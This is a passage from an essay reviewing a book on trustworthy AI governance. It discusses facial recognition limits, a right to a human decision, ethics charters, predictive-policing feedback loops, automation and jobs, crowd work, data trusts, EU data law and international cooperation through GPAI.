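The ban on facial recognition resembles a statutory version of Yeung's test. Police may scan faces live in public only for a few purposes, such as finding an abducted child, stopping an imminent threat to life or locating suspects in listed serious crimes. In the imaginary station, they could therefore scan for murder suspects but not for shoplifters. National law must also permit such scanning, each use must be necessary and proportionate, and a court or independent authority must normally approve it first.

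The right to a human decision is the hardest to justify. Casonato appeals to the Italian, French and German practice of giving judgment in the name of the people, and to the tradition of trial by one's peers, which would rule out a machine. But he also reports a study of bail decisions which found, in a simulation, that an algorithm could cut crime by up to 24.8% with no change in jailing rates, or cut the number of people in jail by 42% with no increase in crime. If those results held in practice, a right to a human judge would lead to avoidable crimes or months in jail.

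Casonato proposes that people should make the decisions, with advice from machines, but he acknowledges that a busy judge may simply follow the machine, which would leave the right "a mere formality". The EU's data protection law also lets people consent to fully automated decisions, and he considers consent useless as a safeguard online.

In *London Consultations*, Rivers describes experts still discussing in July 2025 whether the world needs a separate list of such rights.

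### In defence of ethics charters

Lyse Langlois and Catherine Régis accept much of Yeung's complaint in *Analyzing the Contribution of Ethical Charters to Building the Future of Artificial Intelligence Governance*. They describe industry lobbying that replaced exacting principles with vaguer ones, and cite a survey in which 79% of technology workers wanted more practical help with ethical questions. But they think charters can be a step towards law. When a technology is new, legislators know too little to regulate it well. By the time they understand it, companies have invested heavily and will resist regulation. A charter is quicker to write, and because it binds nobody, people may discuss the problems more candidly.

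Some principles are easier to turn into law than others. Respect for autonomy is already part of many legal systems, whereas nobody can enforce a bare duty to be "just". Langlois and Régis's preferred example is the Montréal Declaration of 2018, which experts and members of the public wrote together. Legal scholars have since used it to argue that patients should have to consent to a doctor's use of AI, not just be told about it. Ben Wagner, a well-known critic of ethics codes, made an exception for the Declaration in remarks to Canadian parliamentarians recorded by openparliament.ca.

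According to the chapter, the policy that participants asked for most during the consultation on the Declaration was more legal protection. This supports both sides, because the charter helped reveal that demand, but the people who worked on it evidently didn't think a charter was enough.

The AI Act supports Langlois and Régis's view that ethics can be a source of law. Its preamble cites the EU expert group's ethics guidelines, and several of the group's requirements, including human oversight and technical robustness, became legal duties for high-risk systems. The Act also supports Yeung's view that such duties need enforcement, because regulators can fine companies that ignore the Act but could not penalise them for ignoring the guidelines. The process has been slow, as the group published its guidelines in April 2019, more than eight years before the main high-risk rules are due to apply.

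Vanessa Nurock, Raja Chatila and Marie-Hélène Parizeau doubt that designers can settle the ethics of a system in advance, by charter or by code. In *What Does "Ethical by Design" Mean?*, Nurock, Chatila and Parizeau start from a dilemma that David Collingridge described in 1981: a technology is easy to change while its effects are unknown, and hard to change once they are clear. They therefore treat AI as an experiment on society, without a control group, and want ethical review at every stage from planning to use. Their approach comes from the ethics of care, a school of moral philosophy that pays particular attention to dependence and vulnerability. They propose four questions:

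1. What do we care about in developing AI?
2. Whom do we care for, and have we attended to the most vulnerable?
3. Do we take care to protect users' choices, rights and needs?
4. Do we "care with" others, by governing AI democratically and watching what it does to democratic institutions?

In the railway station example, the second question would draw attention to passengers whom police wrongly stop and to people who start avoiding trains because of the cameras. A proportionality test could miss those avoiding trains if nobody presented evidence about them. The four questions help identify who has a stake, but they provide no way to weigh these people's interests against those of a murder victim's family. Nurock, Chatila and Parizeau say that they are not offering a procedure.

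### Bias, nudging and feedback loops

Reviewing a system at every stage matters because bias can grow while people use it. Devillers, Fogelman-Soulié and Baeza-Yates (2021), in *AI & Human Values*, discuss predictive policing, where software learns from police records. With invented numbers, the feedback loop works like this:

1. Two districts have equal crime, but police send six patrols to district A and four to district B.
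2. Each patrol records ten offences, so A has 60 on record and B has 40.
3. Software trained on the records predicts that 60% of crime will happen in A.
4. Police again send six patrols to A, and the new records appear to confirm the prediction.

In predictive policing, the original mistake never corrects itself, and it gets worse if commanders send extra patrols to the predicted hot spot. Collecting better data can cause other harm. IBM tried to fix bias in face recognition by assembling a million photographs, but took them from the website Flickr without asking the people in them. Devillers and colleagues also worry about nudges, which steer people's choices without removing any options. For example, making organ donation the default can nearly double the share of donors. A talking device that detects emotions could use similar techniques on children or elderly people. The AI Act bans systems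 that exploit vulnerabilities such as age in ways likely to cause significant harm, but a mild sales nudge would probably fall outside the ban.

### How many jobs?

Yuko Harayama, Michela Milano and colleagues divide *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work* among economists and policy specialists, who don't all agree. The best-known number in the debate comes from Carl Frey and Michael Osborne, who estimated in 2013 that 47% of American jobs were at risk of automation. Harayama and colleagues point out that this was an estimate of what technology could do over an unspecified number of years, not a forecast of job losses.

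Céline Antonin presents research she did with three other economists on French manufacturing from 1994 to 2015. They measured automation by the electricity that motors used in production. When a plant's automation rose by 1%, its employment rose by 0.2% immediately and by 0.4% after ten years. Unskilled workers benefited as well as skilled ones. This is probably because automated plants become more productive, sell more and hire more people, even though each product takes less labour.

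Across whole industries, though, employment grew significantly only where firms faced international competition. French plants may have won some of their sales from foreign rivals, whose workers don't appear in French data. That is an important gap for a book about humanity as a whole. The authors also cite job losses found in studies of industrial robots.

Richard Baldwin thinks that disruption in services "will come faster than most believe", because world flows of information have doubled every couple of years for decades, while factories and ports take years to build. AI takes over part of professionals' work, while translation software and freelancing platforms let people abroad compete for the rest, which Baldwin calls "telemigration". One of his examples is James Yoon, a California patent lawyer whose fee has risen from $400 an hour in 1999 to $1,100, and who needs a team only a quarter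 as large now that he has AI tools. The example does not show whether the other three-quarters of the team found work elsewhere.

The two economists' arguments are hard to combine because Antonin's evidence applies to AI only if AI continues earlier automation, and Baldwin warns against drawing lessons from that history. The chapter presents both views in the same section without choosing between them. Baldwin has the better case on relevance, since we can learn little from electric motors about software that reads court documents. But Baldwin offers mostly examples rather than measurements like Antonin's.

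To choose between them, researchers would need data like Antonin's for services, covering the same firms before and after they adopt AI. A fall in employment in one occupation would not be enough. If call centres in rich countries cut staff, for example, chatbots might have replaced the workers, or telemigration might have moved the jobs abroad. A count of jobs also would not show whether the displaced workers had found new ones at lower pay.

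### What kind of jobs?

Janine Berg of the International Labour Organization (ILO) thinks the debate neglects the quality of the jobs AI creates. People label images and remove pornography from social media so that AI systems can work. The ILO surveyed 3,500 of these workers, from 75 countries, on five platforms in 2015 and 2017. More than 80% had studied beyond secondary school. Average pay was between $2 and $6.50 an hour. Workers spent about 20 minutes of every hour on unpaid tasks such as looking for work, and 88% wanted more work.

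Software also manages crowd workers. A platform may give the same task to three people and reject the answer that differs from the other two, even if it is correct. The worker then loses the payment, and their approval rate falls. On Amazon Mechanical Turk, clients commonly require a rate of at least 95%, so a few wrongful rejections can cut off access to better work.

Harayama and colleagues report an ILO commission's proposal for international minimum standards, which could let workers challenge their ratings and take their records to another platform. The EU's Platform Work Directive of 2024 sets some standards of this kind. It requires a human to make any decision to suspend or close a worker's account, and member states had until 2 December 2026 to put it into national law. This requirement is close to Casonato's third right, but the directive protects only people who work in the EU,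 and much of the labelling is done elsewhere.

The policy specialists are less specific about everyone else. Andrew Wyckoff, then a director at the OECD, favours training and social protection that doesn't depend on the type of contract. Anousheh Karvar, the French government's delegate to the ILO's governing body, asks what workers should train for, and wants employers, workers and customers to work out the answer together. Casonato is more pessimistic. He expects an initial loss of at least 10% of jobs and thinks that retraining displaced workers for AI-related work may be "utterly impracticable".

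## Data trusts, international cooperation and the book's reception

Casonato compares internet users to employees, who can bargain together by joining a union. In *Democratising the Digital Revolution*, Delacroix, Pineau and Montgomery propose a similar arrangement called a data trust, in which trustees manage people's data rights on their behalf.

### Why consent and ownership fail

European data protection law lets people see, erase and move the data that companies hold about them. Delacroix and colleagues argue that such laws suit single decisions with large effects better than small disclosures that add up. Suppose that one app records when a woman sleeps, another what she buys and a third where she walks. She might reasonably agree to each, but a company that combined all three could infer that she is pregnant, which she never agreed to reveal. She also could not easily trace where her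 data went. The chapter cites a 2018 study of almost a million apps, which found that most contained third-party trackers and one in five shared data with more than twenty outside parties.

The authors blame this gap partly on history, saying that in the 1990s the drafters of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) were thinking about major decisions. The authors seem to have confused the GDPR, which the European Commission proposed in 2012, with the 1995 directive it replaced, but their argument doesn't depend on the date.

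The book's discussion of data trusts rejects individual ownership of data in a single sentence. This is probably right, but the reasons need explaining. An owner can sell the data, which gives the buyer control. One person's records are also worth very little, so a company with ten million users has no reason to negotiate when one of them threatens to leave, but it has to if two million threaten to leave together.

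The historical model for the data trust is the land society. In 19th-century Britain the right to vote depended on owning land, which most people could not afford. Members of a land society pooled their money, bought a plot and divided it among themselves, and each of them gained a vote. A data trust pools its members' data in a similar way, but no law obliges a company to bargain with it. Land societies only had to help people qualify for a vote that the law already gave to landowners.

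### How a data trust would work

A data trust for people with diabetes who wear glucose monitors might work like this:

1. Members authorise the trust to exercise their data rights. The trust need not store the data itself.
2. The trust's founding terms state what it is for. They might allow medical research and forbid sales to insurers.
3. A company asks for the data to train a model. The trustees negotiate security, permitted uses and any payment for all the members at once.
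4. If the company breaks the agreement, the trustees can use the members' rights against it, for example by demanding that it erase their data.
5. Trustees owe members a fiduciary duty, which means undivided loyalty. Members can take trustees to court if they put their own interests first.

Delacroix and colleagues imagine many trusts with different attitudes to risk, so that people could shop around and switch. They expect trustees to become a profession, as doctors and lawyers did. They compare the trust with three alternatives:

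| Structure | How it works | The chapter's objection |
|---|---|---|
| Public databank | A public body manages data to provide services | Individuals have little say over how it uses their data |
| Cooperative | Members pool data for a particular purpose | It rests on contract or company law, without a trustee's duty of loyalty |
| Contract | A company sets terms and the user accepts them | Users can rarely change the terms |

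The objection to cooperatives is the weakest of the three. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a proposal by Hardjono and Pentland for data cooperatives modelled on credit unions, which, like trusts, would owe their members a fiduciary duty. The paper rates cooperatives highly on collective choice and on returning the benefits to members. A trust protects its members but need not give them a vote, which is a problem for a chapter about democratising data. Delacroix and colleagues say only that some trusts might consult members more than others.

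The legal basis is also uncertain. The first step requires people to hand their rights to a trustee. The GDPR allows this in limited circumstances, which the chapter mentions only in a note. Lawyers working with the Open Data Institute, a British non-profit, concluded in 2019 that trust law was inappropriate because data cannot be the property of a trust. Ben McFarlane, an Oxford law professor, replied that a trust could instead hold people's rights over the data. GPAI's *Enabling data sharing for social benefit through data trusts* describes this dispute and notes that Germany has no trust law, though its savings banks have duties similar to those of trustees.

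### What people have built

The Open Data Institute had run three data trust pilots before the book appeared. Out-Law, a legal news service, reports that they covered wildlife recordings, food waste, and energy and parking data in the London borough of Greenwich. The pilots mostly helped organisations share data, so they did little to test whether individuals could gain bargaining power.

GPAI's data governance group started its own data trusts project in 2021. The Open Data Institute and the Aapti Institute surveyed 45 people who ran or studied such projects. The respondents were optimistic about data trusts, as people who already work in a field usually are. Most of the projects reviewed performed four or five of the six functions that GPAI expected of a data trust, and none performed all six. They often lacked the trustee function, the feature that Delacroix and colleagues thought set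 trusts apart. Two of the three case studies, Driver's Seat and MIDATA, were cooperatives.

More pilots followed in 2022. Gardner (2022) describes plans for a trust in the Devon fishing town of Brixham and another based on a study of Scottish pregnancies and births. University of Cambridge's *How can we… use AI to support clinical decision-making in intensive care?* (2023) describes a third pilot, which concerned data from general practice. These accounts describe the pilots' aims but do not report a trust winning better terms from a company.

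*My Voice, Your Voice, Our Voice* (Ding, Jäger and colleagues, 2024) reports on a project with 15 British choirs, which recorded songs for the artists Holly Herndon and Mat Dryhurst to train AI models for an exhibition at the Serpentine gallery in London. Only 4% of the singers surveyed were uncomfortable with the artists training a model on their voices, but over 25% were uncomfortable with other people doing so. Over 92% were interested in credit for their choir, against 34% for themselves. A simple choice between opting in and opting out would therefore have missed much of what the singers cared about, as Delacroix and colleagues would have predicted. Support for licensing is less certain. In a separate online poll, 90% of voters agreed to share the recordings with users who kept to the licence, but only 37 people voted.

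The organisers called the project the Choral Data Trust Experiment, but it did not rely on trust law. The singers signed contracts with a company belonging to the Serpentine, and soloists could also authorise the company to exercise their data rights. An independent data steward dealt with the choirs, but the Serpentine was also staging the exhibition that needed their recordings. A trustee with a duty of undivided loyalty could not easily have staged the exhibition while also acting for the singers.

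### EU law on data intermediaries

The EU has regulated these organisations without requiring them to be trusts. According to the text in Hannes Snellman's *Chapter III*, its Data Governance Act requires anyone who plans to offer a "data intermediation service" to notify a national authority first. Such a service connects people or companies that have data with those that want to use it. The European Commission explains that the service must be legally separate from the provider's other business. The provider may use the data it acquires only to improve the service, and its prices may not depend on whether a customer buys something else. Article 12 of the Act also obliges providers to act in people's best interest when helping them exercise their rights. This duty comes close to a trustee's but covers a narrower range of decisions.

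Few organisations have taken this route. According to a European Commission staff paper from late 2025, 27 intermediaries had registered, compared with the 100 to 150 the Commission had expected. Governments were partly to blame, since six member states had still not named an authority. Providers also complained about cost, and one mid-sized company put the overhead of splitting off its service at more than €1 million.

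The Commission therefore wants to make registration voluntary and drop the rule on separate companies. It estimates that this would cut an intermediary's fixed costs by 17% and attract 21 to 36 new providers. But it calculates the number of new providers as a percentage of 150, the top of its original forecast for the market. Only 27 providers exist, and the same percentages would add about four to six. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objects that the wider package shifts control towards companies that hold data, partly through the lighter rules for intermediaries.

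Another part of the package may matter more to data trusts. KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) reports that EU governments want the GDPR to state that companies may process personal data for AI without consent, on the basis of a "legitimate interest". Many developers already rely on this basis, but its legality is disputed. If the GDPR confirms it, trustees will not be able to bargain by withholding consent and will have to use weaker tools, such as the right to object. The change is not yet law. Governments agreed their position in October 2026, and Parliament expects to settle its own in February 2027.

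### Why countries should cooperate

A data trust depends on national law, but the companies it would bargain with operate across borders. *A Framework for Global Cooperation on Artificial Intelligence and its Governance* (Ala-Pietilä and Smuha, 2021) discusses why countries should cooperate on AI, in which areas, and how. Pekka Ala-Pietilä chaired the EU expert group, and Nathalie Smuha is a legal scholar at KU Leuven.

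Ala-Pietilä and Smuha start from the "race to AI". Almost every national strategy promises leadership, often by comparison with a rival. If governments believe that one country's gain must be another's loss, they will protect their own companies and ignore harm abroad, and in the end everyone may lose. Ala-Pietilä and Smuha want a level playing field, with minimum rules based on shared values and free competition beyond those rules. They borrow the business term "coopetition" for rivals who cooperate on some things and compete on others.

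They present the problem largely as one of mindset. A change of mindset may not be enough, as an example with invented numbers shows. Two countries each choose whether to test AI carefully or rush. If both are careful, each gains 3, and if both rush, each gains 1. A country that is careful while the other rushes gains 0.

- If rushing alone is worth 2, each country prefers to be careful as long as it expects the other to be. A change of mindset could solve the problem.
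- If rushing alone is worth 4, each country does better by rushing whatever the other does, even if both understand perfectly well that they are heading for a bad result.

In the second case they need rules with penalties for breaking them. If a country that rushed alone lost 2 because others closed their markets to its products, its gain would fall from 4 to 2, and being careful would make sense again. A level playing field could do this, but only if somebody enforced it.

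According to Ala-Pietilä and Smuha, countries that share values and compete only for markets can agree on rules fairly easily. Countries with different political values can cooperate while their interests coincide, but their agreements are likely to be shallower and may collapse when those interests change. Ala-Pietilä and Smuha expect rivals to cooperate most readily against shared dangers that no country can control alone, such as attacks on critical infrastructure.

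### What they should agree on

People board a plane without knowing the pilot because they trust aviation's certificates, inspections and compensation rules, which are similar across the world. Ala-Pietilä and Smuha want the same for AI. They treat AI systems, data and infrastructure as a "trinity" because the systems need data to learn from and infrastructure to run on, so rules for the systems alone would not be enough.

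They want countries to move closer on data ownership, privacy and technical formats, and they mention data trusts as a partial answer to conflicts between individuals and society. On infrastructure, they worry about the few companies that control access to it, its energy use, and the countries that still lack basic internet connections. They also want cooperation in particular domains, such as health care, disinformation and military AI. The list is very long, even though they warn that cooperation is expensive and needs priorities. They say higher risks deserve more cooperation, but they do not rank the risks.

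Their most useful claim is that agreeing on how to demonstrate compliance is "equally if not more important" than agreeing on the requirements. In their example, two countries demand different levels of accuracy from an AI system. Without a common procedure for measuring accuracy, neither country can tell whether a system meets the level it demands.

Suppose that country A requires a skin cancer detector to be 95% accurate and country B requires 90%. The developer tests it mostly on light-skinned patients and reports 96%, but a laboratory with more varied patients finds 88%. The detector passes in both countries on the first test and fails in both on the second, so the outcome depends on which test is used. If the countries agree on one test, they can keep their different thresholds, and a result of 92% would allow B to approve the detector and A to refuse it.

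However, choosing a measure is partly a substantive decision. If only 1% of patients have cancer, a program that always answers "no cancer" is 99% accurate and would satisfy both countries. The countries would also have to agree on how many cancers a detector may miss, and for which patients. Requirements such as human oversight are even harder to measure. The long delays to the technical standards for the EU's AI Act suggest that Ala-Pietilä and Smuha were right about where the difficulty lies.

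### Existing forums and the case of GPAI

Ala-Pietilä and Smuha recommend using existing organisations by default, since new ones take time and money to set up. They say founders of a new forum should first map what exists, then show that no organisation has the mandate or that those with one are too slow or exclusive. They accept overlap between forums because each has its own focus, such as human rights for the Council of Europe and growth and trade for the OECD. To avoid duplicating work, the forums should form a "network of networks" by sharing information and inviting each other as observers. Groups of like-minded countries can go further if they remain open to others.

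A country outside an agreement may see no reason to take on the burden of joining if it already benefits from safer products made under other countries' rules. If the rules hurt it, it may join, or it may boycott the agreement if that is less burdensome.

The chapter names GPAI as an example of a new initiative but does not apply this test, which GPAI has trouble passing. Twelve of its fourteen founding countries already belonged to the OECD, which had published AI principles and opened an AI policy observatory in 2019. GPAI took two years to set up after the first Canadian and French statement. The United States joined on the understanding that GPAI would not set standards, so GPAI could not write the common requirements that Ala-Pietilä and Smuha thought most urgent.

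The best argument for GPAI was that it included India and Singapore, the two founding countries outside the OECD, and gave independent experts their own projects. In July 2024 the members of GPAI and the OECD agreed to combine their work on AI in one partnership of 44 countries, which kept GPAI's name and gave countries outside the OECD equal standing. A separate institution was no longer needed to provide GPAI's advantages. The merger supports the chapter's preference for existing forums, with its qualification that they may have to admit new partners.

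They also warn that richer countries dominate discussions of AI while poorer ones supply data and cheap labour or serve as testing grounds for products. They want funding so that developing countries and civil society groups can take part. Geist pointed out that the Paris forum had the same weakness. GPAI's data trusts survey also found interest concentrated in Europe and North America.

Data trusts are also the clearest case of GPAI taking up an idea from the book. Delacroix and colleagues ended their chapter by asking whether people could legally hand their rights to trustees, and what would happen across borders. GPAI commissioned a legal review of both questions in 11 jurisdictions. It found that Canada, Australia and South Korea had yet to recognise a clear right to move personal data, and that even countries with a tradition of trust law had not developed that law as England had.

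The influence probably came more through people than through the book. Neil Lawrence, a Cambridge computer scientist whose discussions at the forum helped inspire the chapter, co-led GPAI's project. His research group, ML@CL, helped plan the project and lists the chapter among its related publications. But GPAI's report cites an earlier paper on "bottom-up data trusts" by Delacroix and Lawrence as the source of its definition.

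### Reviews and citations

The book seems to have had no published reviews. Crossref, a registry of references submitted by publishers, listed 59 citations of "Trustworthy AI", 17 of Ala-Pietilä and Smuha's chapter and 3 of the editors' introduction in its records from April to June 2026. The counts include passing mentions and omit references that publishers do not submit. The gap is still large enough to suggest that readers come for individual chapters, and that few scholars have taken up the editors' test of social acceptability.

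Citations of the book may understate how far its arguments have spread, because several contributors were summarising work they published at greater length elsewhere. The choir project tried out much of what Delacroix and colleagues had proposed, and Delacroix's research centre supported it, yet Ding and colleagues cite her earlier paper with Lawrence. Scholars may likewise cite the fuller versions of Russell's off-switch argument and Yeung's human rights regime instead of the book.
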